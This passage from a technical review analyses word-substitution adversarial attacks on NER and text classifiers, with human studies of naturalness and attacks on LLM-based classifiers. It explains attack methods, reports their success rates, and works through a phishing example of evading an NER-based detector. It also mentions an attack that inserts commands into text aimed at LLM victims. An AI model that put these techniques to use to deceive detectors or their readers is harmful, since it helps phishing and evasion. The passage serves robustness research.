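| Context words changed | 13.8% | 6.9% |

They conclude that the ranking is crucial to the attack's success. The last two rows don't show that it also makes the sentences worse. The share of words changed is an average over successful attacks, and the similarity figure probably is too. Without the ranking, the attack succeeded on only a quarter as many names, presumably the easiest ones. If the ranked attack also changed 6.9% of the context words for those names, it would need to change only about 16% for the others to reach its average of 13.8%. The ranking may therefore have harmed none of the sentences that both versions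 attacked successfully.

The drop in the success rate is harder to explain. The attack normally works through all the replaceable words until it succeeds, so a worse order should mainly cause more changes, but the unranked attack made fewer. It may have tried only one or a few random words per name, since one change among 14 or 15 context words is about 6.9%. In that case, the experiment varied the number of attempts as well as the order.

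Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested the order more directly, though on text classification. They kept the candidates, constraints and victim model the same and set no limit on queries. The table shows success rates against BERT on business reviews from Yelp and on short film reviews:

| Candidate source | Yelp, ranked by deletion | Yelp, random order | Film, ranked by deletion | Film, random order |
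|---|---|---|---|---|
| word vectors | 33.7% | 29.9% | 17.0% | 17.6% |
| HowNet | 91.9% | 72.3% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| WordNet | 54.3% | 53.9% | 54.0% | 53.4% |

The ranking made a large difference in only one of the six comparisons, and even that difference was much smaller than the fourfold one in the NER study. An attack that can eventually try every word does not depend heavily on which words it tries first.

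A slower search shows that word selection can improve strength and similarity together. It doesn't rank the words in advance. At each step, it tests every candidate for every remaining word and keeps the best change. Yoo and colleagues report these results for Yelp reviews with candidates from word vectors:

| | Ranked by deletion | Best change at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33.7% | 39.5% |
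| Words changed | 6.85% | 3.41% |
| Sentence similarity | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| Increase in perplexity | 47.2% | 21.5% |
| Queries per success | 189 | 810 |

With the same source of substitutes, the slower search fooled the victim model more often and changed half as many words, but it needed four times as many queries. The figures for words changed, similarity and perplexity cover only texts on which every search method succeeded.

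### Integrated gradients

With white-box access, an attacker can estimate how important each word is from gradients instead of by deleting words. But a plain gradient can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

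Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, such as its score for one label, and xᵢ is one number in the input. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x gets an importance of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

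For text, the baseline replaces every word vector with zeros. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line and averages them.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the score for "organisation" is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 for the sentence, the word scores add up to 0.8. This total doesn't determine how to divide the credit between words that work together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while an older method from economics gives half to each. They consider the choice somewhat subjective, but prove that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)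 points out that such proofs fix the family of methods and the path in advance.

Ranking words by gradient is not necessarily better for an attack than ranking them by deletion. In 12 of 15 comparisons by Yoo and colleagues, ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with an unknown word worked at least as well as ranking them by the plain gradient. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses importance scores for defense, to choose which words of a text to test for signs of an attack.

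### Balancing names and context words

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*, attack BERT recognisers with a method that can change both names and context words. This is the published version of the attack compared with SeqAttack earlier. It uses integrated gradients to score each word separately, whereas Chen and colleagues score how a context word interacts with a name.

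Integrated gradients rarely selected names. Context words make up 83.2% of CoNLL-2003 but 98.9% of the words selected as most important. On OntoNotes, the figures are 91.1% and 96.1%. Jin and colleagues wanted a more balanced selection, since recognisers are also vulnerable to new names. Their attack has four steps:

1. It separates the vectors of the names from the influence of their context.
2. It ranks all the words with integrated gradients and selects the top one or three.
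3. It replaces a selected name with one of up to ten names from the same Wikidata category, and a context word with one of five suggestions from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.
4. It keeps the sentences most similar to the original, at most ten, and checks whether any of them fools the victim.

For example, "Manchester United" can become "FC Barcelona", because Wikidata lists both as football clubs, and "matches" can become "games".

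The first step uses three small networks. An encoder compresses the vectors of the names, E, and a decoder reconstructs them as Ê. A discriminator tries to recover the context vectors, C, from the compressed version, and its guess is Ĉ. Training minimises

L = MSE(E, Ê) − β × MSE(C, Ĉ)

where MSE is the mean squared error and β is 0.5. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.2. If the discriminator's error is 0.6, then L = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the compressed vectors reveal more about the context and the discriminator's error falls to 0.1, L rises to 0.15. Training therefore favours name vectors that reveal little about the context.

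However, the discriminator has to be trained to reduce its error. If all three networks minimised L, the discriminator could learn to predict badly, and the name vectors would not have to change. Jin and colleagues give no separate objective for the discriminator. The step did have the intended effect on selection, as the share of context words fell to 81.3% on CoNLL-2003 and 91.4% on OntoNotes.

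### One, two or three words

The attack limits the number of changed words, so its CoNLL-2003 results give the clearest figures on the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength in NER. The two-word figures come from the earlier version by Jin and colleagues.

| Attack | Attack rate | Words changed | Similarity | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most one word | 36% | 11% | 91% | 82 |
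| at most two words | 45% | 13% | 90% | 81 |
| at most three words | 54% | 22% | 84% | 79 |
| RockNER | 54% | 35% | 64% | 80 |

Allowing a second word raises the attack rate by nine points and lowers similarity by only one. A third word raises the attack rate by another nine points but lowers similarity by six. The trade-off looks much worse when attack strength is measured by F1, which falls by only three points between the one-word and three-word attacks. On OntoNotes, the same step raises the attack rate from 33% to 42% and lowers F1 from 65 to 51, while similarity falls from 86% to 79%.

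On CoNLL-2003, RockNER matches the attack rate of the three-word attack, but its sentences are 20 points less similar to the originals. The attack rate therefore does not determine how much similarity is lost. On OntoNotes, the three-word attack does better than RockNER on all four measures, with a higher attack rate (42% against 37%) and fewer than half as many changed words.

Word selection only partly explains this advantage. RockNER replaces every name and does not test its sentences on this victim model, while Jin and colleagues prefer similar sentences and check up to ten of them. Replacing every name also lowers the similarity score even when the new names fit, so the 20-point gap may exaggerate the difference a reader would notice.

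The earlier version describes the context substitutes as coming from GPT-2, not GPT-J, yet reports identical results for one and three words. The results therefore cannot show whether GPT-J, the larger model, is a better source of substitutes.

### Whether the ranking or the names make the difference

Jin and colleagues also tested other ways of selecting words. TF-IDF favours words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, without using the victim model. KernelSHAP estimates each word's importance by fitting a weighted linear regression. The table shows F1 under attack, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. The full method's results match those of its one-word attack on CoNLL-2003 and its three-word attack on OntoNotes.

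| Word selection | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 90 | 58 |
| random | 87 | 61 |
| KernelSHAP | 86 | 61 |
| integrated gradients without separating names from context | 86 | 69 |
| full method | 82 | 51 |

On both datasets, selecting words at random lowers F1 about 70% as much as the full method does. Integrated gradients without the separation step does about as well as random selection on CoNLL-2003 and worse on OntoNotes. One likely reason is that it almost never selects names, which are the easier target.

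The separation step raises the share of names among the selected words on CoNLL-2003 from 1.1% to 18.7%, and the attack rate from 25% to 36%. Selecting more names could explain the whole increase if replacing a name succeeded about 87% of the time and replacing a context word about 24%. This is plausible given how often the entity attack by Dirkson and colleagues succeeded. However, that attack had more attempts per name.

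The ranking still seems to help. On CoNLL-2003, random selection should pick names about as often as the full method, but it leaves F1 five points higher. A useful baseline would select names and context words in fixed proportions and rank each group separately. It might achieve the same balance without the three extra networks.

The figures for unaltered text are less reliable. Jin and colleagues give the victim model's original F1 on OntoNotes as 90.3 in the main results and 90 in the comparison of selection methods, but 98 in the test of the separation step. The 98 was probably copied by mistake from CoNLL-2003, where the original F1 is 98. That score is unusually high even for CoNLL-2003, since it matches one that Simoncini and Spanakis measured on sentences the victim already handled well.

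### Adversarial training

Jin and colleagues then trained the recognisers on altered sentences. Their abstract reports F1 improvements of 8% on CoNLL-2003 and 18% on OntoNotes. These are percentage-point gains under attack, not on ordinary text. With three changed words on CoNLL-2003, the gain would raise F1 from 79 to about 87, still 11 points below the original score. The paper does not report F1 on unaltered text after this training, so the training may have lowered accuracy there.

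In the earlier version, Jin and colleagues found that training helped more when the examples contained more changed words. This is weak evidence for using heavily altered sentences, because F1 under those attacks started lower and had more room to rise. The same problem affects their comparison with BERT-Attack, whose examples raised F1 under attack by 5 points. If that figure comes from SeqAttack's published results, the model started from an F1 of 89 instead of 79.

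## How human readers judge the altered text

Almost all the evidence on how people judge word substitutions comes from text classification, mainly of sentiment in reviews. The only evidence for NER is a set of grammar ratings from Dirkson and colleagues, in which synonyms lowered scores by about half a point out of five. The classification studies also cover whether the meaning changed and whether readers suspected the text had been altered, and they test attacks that use the same sources of substitutes as the NER attacks.

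Attack designers tend to report good results. *Is BERT Really Robust?* claims that TextFooler preserves both meaning and grammar. Other researchers later found mostly less favourable results, but their findings vary widely, largely because they asked people different questions.

### Whether the changes preserve the meaning

Morris and colleagues showed ten people each altered review next to its original and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's reviews averaged 3.28, and those altered by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages are below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one.

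Hauser and colleagues had people rate single substitutions from attacks on Yelp reviews and news. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs shown alone, and five people rated each of another 100 shown in a short extract. They rated how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Source | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5 in context |
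|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | masked model, word visible | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | masked model, word hidden | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

People rated WordNet's synonyms as highly as those from word vectors when they did not see the sentence, but lower when they did. This would be expected if many of WordNet's synonyms belong to the wrong sense. The 13% that people accepted also suggests that Chiang and Lee's automatic count, in which only 20% of PWWS's substitutes had the right sense, was not too low.

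The same two studies also agree on the order of the other sources. In Chiang and Lee's counts of synonyms with the right sense, word vectors came first among these, followed by BERT with the original word visible, and then BERT with it hidden. People accepted more substitutes than would be expected from those counts, partly because attacks filter their candidates.

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks consist only of acceptable substitutions:

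P(valid) = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single substitutions that people accept. TextFooler's q is 24%, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Overall, about 4% of TextFooler's attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid, which gives the range of 96% to 99% invalid attacks mentioned earlier.

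The formula assumes people judge each change independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate generous, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the definition is strict, because one doubtful word invalidates a whole text even if the correct answer is still obvious. The ratings also depend on the instructions. In a first trial, many people accepted pairs such as "good" and "bad", so the researchers added a note that fitting the same context is not enough.

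Two of the same researchers had reported a much better result a year earlier. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found that people classified altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. That study used a different attack and a different task, in which people judged the sentiment of a whole review instead of the meaning of one highlighted word. In *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of altered prompts for language models, five volunteers found at least 85% of the examples acceptable, after the researchers had tuned the attacks to preserve meaning.

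### Thresholds set by people

When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell on all five of their datasets, from 85–95% to 5–15%. The average meaning rating rose to about 4.06. People guessing whether a short film review was real or altered were right 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it. Chance is 50%, so some alterations are noticeable even under strict constraints.

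The classifiers may be more or less vulnerable than these low success rates suggest. Hauser and colleagues object that people also accepted some substitutions below the new thresholds, so the strict version discards valid examples. Chiang and Lee found that it also keeps invalid ones. Many of the remaining examples just put a verb into the wrong form, which both the similarity thresholds and LanguageTool tend to allow.

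Even a smaller correction weakens TextFooler considerably. According to Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one, as BAE does, though Chiang and Lee list it as comparing with the original. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. This correction would affect an NER attack that changes a single word much less, because the only previous version is the original.

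### Whether readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts of at most 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts in random order. For each text, they judged the sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer had altered it, they marked the words that looked changed. In later parts, participants learned how many words had changed and compared altered texts with their originals.

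The table groups the attacks by source. FGA and IGA are genetic attacks, and the last column uses a scale from 1 to 4.

| Source | Attack | Original label kept | Suspected | Changed words found | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | 75% | 66% | 50% | 2.09 |
| HowNet | PSO | 64% | 69% | 47% | 1.99 |
| word vectors | TextFooler | 86% | 62% | 45% | 2.47 |
| word vectors | FGA | 84% | 47% | 48% | 2.67 |
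| word vectors | IGA | 88% | 59% | 53% | 2.58 |
| word vectors | Kuleshov | 87% | 64% | 58% | 2.09 |
| masked model | BAE | 55% | 51% | 35% | 1.70 |
| masked model | BERT-Attack | 71% | 64% | 30% | 2.07 |
| masked model | CLARE | 55% | 56% | 45% | 1.70 |
| none | original text | 89% | 21% | – | – |

Readers suspected 60% of the altered texts overall. The results for TextFooler are close to those of Morris and colleagues, whose participants suspected 57% of the altered texts and 19% of the originals. In both studies, which had different participants, readers often noticed these changes but also missed many of them.

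Readers suspected text altered using word vectors about as often as text altered using masked models, on average 58% and 57% of the time. The rates differ more between attacks that use the same source of substitute words, such as FGA and Kuleshov. Substitutes from masked models are harder to spot than those from word vectors, but they change the meaning of the text more often. Readers found 37% of the words changed using masked models, compared with about half of those changed using word vectors. They gave the original label only 61% of the time with masked models, but almost always with word vectors.

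*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, shows how two attacks altered a sentence about a machine learning model. TextFooler produced "The paragon can also be used", which readers would stumble over. BERT-Attack kept "model" but produced "explicit relation discovery" where TextFooler's version has "implicit", a phrase that reads well but means the opposite. Neither change would affect an entity label.

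Dyrmishi and colleagues chose examples spread evenly over modification rates of up to 40%, so the suspicion rates don't describe a typical altered text. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed. FGA and IGA cannot change more than 20% of the words, which may be one reason why readers suspected FGA's texts least.

Readers' suspicion also depended on how clear they found the text. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they found unclear but only 26% of those they found very clear, which is not far above the rate for original texts. A substitution that makes sense in its sentence may therefore go unnoticed even if it changes the meaning.

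Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors do not make a text look altered, but they may have reversed the answers to one question. They asked readers whether a text follows the rules of grammar, and they seem to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. Counted that way, BERT-Attack has the lowest share of texts with errors when readers see them alone (24%) but the highest share with new errors when readers compare them with the originals (55%). CLARE has the reverse pattern, with 54% and 16%. If "yes" means that the grammar is good, the two measures agree. In that case, readers suspected alteration in 73% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 45% of those they thought grammatical.

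### Substitutions written by people

If good substitutes exist but programs fail to find them, people should be better at finding them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a RoBERTa classifier by changing single words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The participants saw how important each word was to the model and how the model's prediction changed after each edit. Other people then rated the edited reviews, along with the versions that four automated attacks produced from the same 170 reviews.

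| Changes made by | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 49% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| TextFooler (word vectors) | 99% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| genetic attack (word vectors) | 38% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| PSO (HowNet) | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |
| BAE (masked model) | 43% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |

The naturalness scale runs from 1 to 5, and the last two columns cover only successful examples that kept the sentiment. People were no better than the programs at producing natural text, and more of their successes changed the sentiment. They had succeeded on 86% of reviews when they weren't told to preserve meaning and grammar, so the task was hard for them too. They needed very few queries, although the count excludes those used to compute each word's importance.

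TextFooler's text lost significantly more naturalness than text altered by PSO or the genetic attack. The genetic attack uses the same word vectors as TextFooler, so the vectors alone cannot explain the greater loss.

Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of TextFooler's successes kept the original sentiment, yet Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 4% are valid. The main reason for the difference is that a review can keep its sentiment even when substitutions change the meaning of individual words. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still found the review very negative, presumably because the rest of it was. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, which raises the 93% figure somewhat.

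### What carries over to entity recognition

Readers notice an odd word whatever task the victim model performs, so of all the findings, those on suspicion should apply best to NER. Suspicion may still be higher or lower than these figures. NER attacks often change only one word, which should arouse less suspicion. But much NER data is news, where a phrase like "gratis racquets" would stand out more than in an online review. Mozes and colleagues likewise expect suitable replacements to be harder to find in formal writing.

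The estimate that only 1% to 4% of attacks on classification preserve the meaning does not apply to named entity recognition, because it depends on the number of words changed. More than 75% of the successful context attacks by Dirkson and colleagues changed one word. If the others changed two, and people accepted 24% of single substitutions, as they did for TextFooler, they would accept 5.8% of the two-word changes (24% squared) and about 19% of all the successful attacks (0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 5.8%). This is still low, but almost five times the upper estimate for classification.

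The results on label preservation carry over least well to NER. Masked models probably do less harm in NER than their 61% suggests, because many changes of meaning leave the entity labels correct. But a single word such as "rackets" can decide an entity's type. Only a study in which people label the names in altered sentences could show which effect is larger.

None of these studies tests replacing names with others of the same type. Dyrmishi and colleagues do discuss an altered fake news story that mentions "Donald Hobo" and consider it ineffective because no such person exists. An entity attack that uses real names avoids this problem, but replacing a famous person's name in a well-known story could be just as conspicuous.

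### The case for imperfect examples

The critics show that most substitutions are poor paraphrases. The best reply is that a poor paraphrase can still expose a dependence that the model should not have. If a recogniser labels "Wilson" as a person in "Wilson offer free rackets", it has made a real error, because the missing verb ending makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the correct label clear and unchanged. On this view, an example has to preserve the labels but need not be natural.

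The studies that criticise the attacks also contain examples that reveal weaknesses in the classifier. Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a negative review, and BERT then classified the review as positive. Chiang and Lee accept that wrong verb forms reveal a weakness in the classifier, but they consider the examples too unreasonable to test it fairly.

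Hauser and colleagues reply that many attacks give the model words that were rare in its training data. On news, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in that data, and their substitutes 18 times. For PWWS the medians were 889 and 24. BERT-Attack's substitutes were much more common, with a median of 344 against 585 for the originals, but people accepted far fewer of them. So much of the synonym attacks' strength seems to come from rare words, and much of BERT-Attack's from changes in meaning. BAE's substitutes were rare and preserved meaning poorly, and it succeeded least often.

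Hauser and colleagues also retrained the classifier on texts in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words with random neighbours from the vector space. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews. When the classifier also combined its predictions for eight randomly altered versions of each text, the success rate fell below 5%. They see this as evidence that the attacks exploit gaps in the training data. But the results fit the defence of imperfect examples equally well, since a weakness can be real even if training removes it. The last figure may also be too optimistic, because the attacker did not know about the combining step and could not adapt to it.

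Which errors matter is still disputed. Odd examples are a relevant test for a recogniser used on social media, where rare words and bad grammar appear every day, but one used on edited news may never encounter them. In either case, a high attack rate on odd sentences is little guide to how often the model will fail in use. For understanding a model, Hauser and colleagues would prefer a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis to one of 80% to 90% with nonsense.

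### Language models as judges

Studies from 2025 and 2026 increasingly use a language model to rate the altered texts. *LBA* used GPT-4o to judge texts altered by five attacks that see only the victim model's final label and can query it very few times. GPT-4o gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the altered film reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones, and judged 28% to 38% of the altered reviews fluent. For three of the attacks, it judged only 10% to 14% of the altered news texts fluent. Substitutions may be more conspicuous in news, but GPT-4o may also find unaltered news summaries less fluent than film reviews, and the results include no fluency rate for the original texts.

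*Q-FAKER* uses ChatGPT as a judge alongside human raters and cites work suggesting that language models can be more reliable than people. *YESciEval* (2025), however, tested language models as judges of answers to scientific questions, including answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged with errors in English syntax. The scores from Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta, mostly matched people's scores on ordinary answers, but it scored the damaged ones too highly. It also sometimes made up its own criteria. A judge that works well on normal text may therefore fail on text that an attack has altered.

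*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) applies the idea to code, where attacks rename variables. GPT-4 rates each name from 1 to 5 on how much it looks like one an experienced programmer would choose. Consistent renaming does not change what a program does, so the judge only has to assess naturalness. In NER, the judge would also have to assess whether the labels are still correct, and it is better to assess naturalness and label correctness separately.

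### How natural an example must be

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that the right standard depends on the use. Four uses of adversarial examples in NER call for different compromises:

| Purpose | What the text must preserve | How natural it must be |
|---|---|---|
| deceive software and a human reader | the attacker's message | about as natural as ordinary text |
| deceive software only | whatever the attacker needs | enough to pass automatic checks |
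| test ordinary variation | the correct labels | something people would really write |
| create training data | the correct labels | less important |

An attacker who must also deceive a person has the hardest task. Suppose a phishing detector uses NER to find the company that an email claims to come from. The attacker wants the recogniser to miss the name and the recipient to believe it, so only a context attack, which leaves the name intact, is useful. If the attack succeeds on a share s of emails and readers suspect a share r of those, then s × (1 − r) fool both the recogniser and the reader, assuming success and suspicion are independent. An attack with an 80% success rate and 60% suspicion fools both with 32% of emails. An attack with a 40% success rate and 20% suspicion achieves the same share but alerts fewer people.

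In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers were suspicious of 21% of the original texts and a much larger share of the texts altered by each of the nine attacks tested. But these readers knew that some texts were altered, and people reading their email are usually less alert. How much oddness readers tolerate also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that raises no suspicion in a young child's homework can do so in an academic paper.

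Naturalness matters much less if only software reads the text, or if its readers are on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues give the example of illegally shared PDF files, whose readers know that someone has altered them and don't care as long as the meaning is intact. The attacker may still have to get past a spelling or grammar checker. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that text with invalid words or broken syntax works poorly against a real system because these checkers detect it easily. Fluent substitutes from a masked model are more likely to pass, even if they change the meaning of the surrounding sentence.

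An auditor who wants to know how a recogniser copes with ordinary variation needs natural, correctly labelled examples, but not a strong attack. Searching for the worst substitute is even a disadvantage, because it selects untypical sentences. The auditor does better to draw plausible substitutes at random and report the average error, as Agarwal and colleagues did with names from different countries. Strict thresholds do the auditor little harm, because a low attack rate is still a valid finding. The auditor can also use changes that people have really made. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests reading-comprehension models on such changes and on synthetic ones, which alter 30% of the text by default.

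For training data, correct labels matter more than style, because a wrong label teaches the model an error. The same survey accepts ungrammatical examples only for training. Hauser and colleagues retrained on heavily altered texts that were certainly unnatural, yet accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed, rising from 94.6% to 94.8% on news and falling from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp reviews. On news, training with random changes took under six hours. A method that generates new adversarial examples throughout training took 160 hours but made the classifier more robust.

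Morris and colleagues trained models on altered film reviews and found no significant gain in robustness, whether they used the 7,382 examples TextFooler produced or the 825 their strict version produced from the same reviews. The larger set slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary text, and the smaller one slightly raised it. Hauser and colleagues did find an improvement from adding 103,026 TextFooler examples on news, but none from adding 179,335 on Yelp reviews, so the number of examples alone does not explain the difference.

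A developer of an entity recogniser should be more careful with random substitutes than these results suggest. A wrong word in a long review rarely changes the review's label, but an example such as "Wilson offered free guidance", with "Wilson" still labelled as a company, would train the recogniser to ignore context it should use.

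## Large language models as source of substitutes and as target

A masked language model scores single words as candidates to fill a gap. A generative language model, such as GPT-4o, writes text and follows instructions, so an attack can prompt it for a phrase or for a new version of the whole sentence. Generative models can also be the target, because some recognisers are now large language models that take a text and return a list of the names in it.

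### Filling a blank and rewriting a sentence

A generative model writes a candidate piece by piece. If s is the sentence with the blank, a candidate made of the words w₁ and w₂ has the probability

p(w₁ w₂ | s) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | s, w₁)

Suppose the blank in the running example comes after "free", and the model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.05 and "gear" a probability of 0.2 after "tennis". The phrase "tennis gear" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and can become a candidate. BERT fills each blank with one vocabulary entry, so the attack would need two blanks in place beforehand to produce a two-word phrase. Jin and colleagues get their context words from GPT-J, which could supply phrases, but their attack uses it only for single words.

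The instruction can also include the original sentence and ask for the same meaning. A masked model can take the original word into account if the attack leaves it visible, but the substitute still has to stand in the same place. Synonyms from a dictionary have the same limitation, which is how "gratis racquets" came about. English has an ordinary way to avoid the word "free", but it takes three words in a different position:

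> Wilson offered rackets at no charge before the tournament in New York.

Generative models don't always produce substitutes that are fluent and follow the instruction. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter test sentences from several tasks, including NER, in 17 ways. For most kinds of change, crowd workers checked whether each alteration followed the instruction and was fluent. They accepted 93% of the rewrites in casual style and 75% of the replacements of a word by a synonym, a broader or narrower term, an idiom or an invented word. When GPT-4o had to replace a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, they accepted only 50%. The model was more reliable when it could reword freely than when it had to find one word of a particular kind, although some of the rejected sentences may have been fluent but not followed the instruction.

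### Labels after a rewrite

Rewriting breaks the match between words and labels. The new sentence has twelve words instead of ten, and copying the old labels by position gives this result:

| Word | Copied label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| offered, rackets, at, no, charge, before, the | O | O |
| tournament | B-LOC | O |
| in | I-LOC | O |
| New | none | B-LOC |
| York | none | I-LOC |

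A victim model that finds both names would have an F1 of only 0.5, because the copied labels mark "tournament in" as a place. Here a program can repair the labels by searching the new sentence for "Wilson" and "New York".

The search fails if the rewrite changes the names. In "Wilson gave away rackets before the New York Open", the search would still label "New York" as a location, but the correct entity is now "New York Open", an event. "The company gave away rackets" drops the name "Wilson" altogether. Keeping the names fixed prevents such deletions but not the first error, since "New York" is intact inside "New York Open". A rewrite can also leave a name untouched and still change its type, as with "guidance".

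Otmakhova and colleagues had people label the altered sentences without seeing the original labels. This is the safest method, but it is difficult in NER. For the three kinds of change with published figures, majority agreement among annotators was 59% to 67%, compared with 79% to 91% in the other tasks. The correct answer changed in 94% to 100% of these NER sentences, probably because the answer is a list of names and any new name changes the list.

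### Rewriting with feedback from the victim

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, use generative models to attack text classifiers that are themselves prompted language models. The attack asks a model why the victim chose its label, turns the explanation into a plan for rewriting the text, and revises the text for up to eight rounds. A rewrite succeeds if the victim changes its label and a language model rates the new text as similar enough to the original. For GPT-4o, the minimum was 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results with GPT-4o as both attacker and victim:

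| Text | Attack rate | Encoder similarity | GPT-4o's similarity rating | Missed by a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam messages | 52% | 0.50 | 7.7 | 100% |
| hateful tweets | 97% | 0.52 | 8.6 | 96% |
| toxic comments | 75% | 0.46 | 7.6 | 97% |
| false news claims | 65% | 0.65 | 8.3 | 100% |

The encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder. Nearly all these rewrites would presumably fail the threshold of 0.8 that Dirkson and colleagues set for synonyms. Sultana and colleagues argue that the encoder is poorly suited to measuring similarity. It gives a score of 0.82 to two sentences that call the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o rates the pair 1 out of 10.

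The paper's example of a good rewrite that the encoder scores badly (0.29) shows why the method can't be applied to NER unchanged. The original message announces customer service news from a company called Premier. The rewrite is about a change in billing, leaves out the company's name and adds the date "February 1st". It may still work as spam, but it no longer contains the same entities for a recogniser to find.

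The language model's similarity ratings can also be high when a rewrite changes the meaning. One rewrite of a hateful tweet replaces the insult with "this person", because the attack's instructions explicitly called for removing the offensive language. As in the "guidance" case, a classifier may be correct when it no longer labels the tweet hateful. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge such neutralising effects, so the 97% probably includes many false successes, yet these tweets also have the highest similarity ratings in the table. The tweets rewritten by Llama-3-70B had an encoder similarity of only 0.10, but Llama gave them an average rating of 7.7.

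The evidence on naturalness is also weak, as the study has no human ratings. The perplexity filter flags only texts that are stranger than about 99% of the unaltered ones, so it is easy to pass when the unaltered texts are tweets and spam. With Llama as the target, the filter also missed at least 94% of the texts from another attack on four of five datasets. That attack inserts commands to the model into the text, and Sultana and colleagues describe these insertions as obvious to a human reader.

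Feedback seems to matter more than using a language model to generate substitutes. An earlier attack also used a language model, but with fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, and it succeeded on about 1% or fewer of the same texts.

### The T5 and Llama 2 results of 2023

The first tests of word substitution on large language models doing NER are a few years old. Jin and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on CoNLL-2003. Their own attack and the random baseline changed at most one word:

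| Attack | Attack rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| RockNER | 26.7% | 40.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| random choice of word | 18.2% | 19.7% |

Random choice achieved about 70% of the full method's attack rate, similar to its share of the full method's F1 loss on BERT. RockNER's attack rate was 18 points higher than the one-word attack's on BERT, but only 1 point higher on Llama 2.

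Both attack rates are lower on Llama 2 than on BERT, but this doesn't establish that Llama 2 is more robust. One changed word made up 19.7% of a sentence on average in the Llama 2 test, compared with 11% in the BERT test. The Llama 2 sentences were therefore probably shorter, and may have contained fewer names that the model could get wrong.

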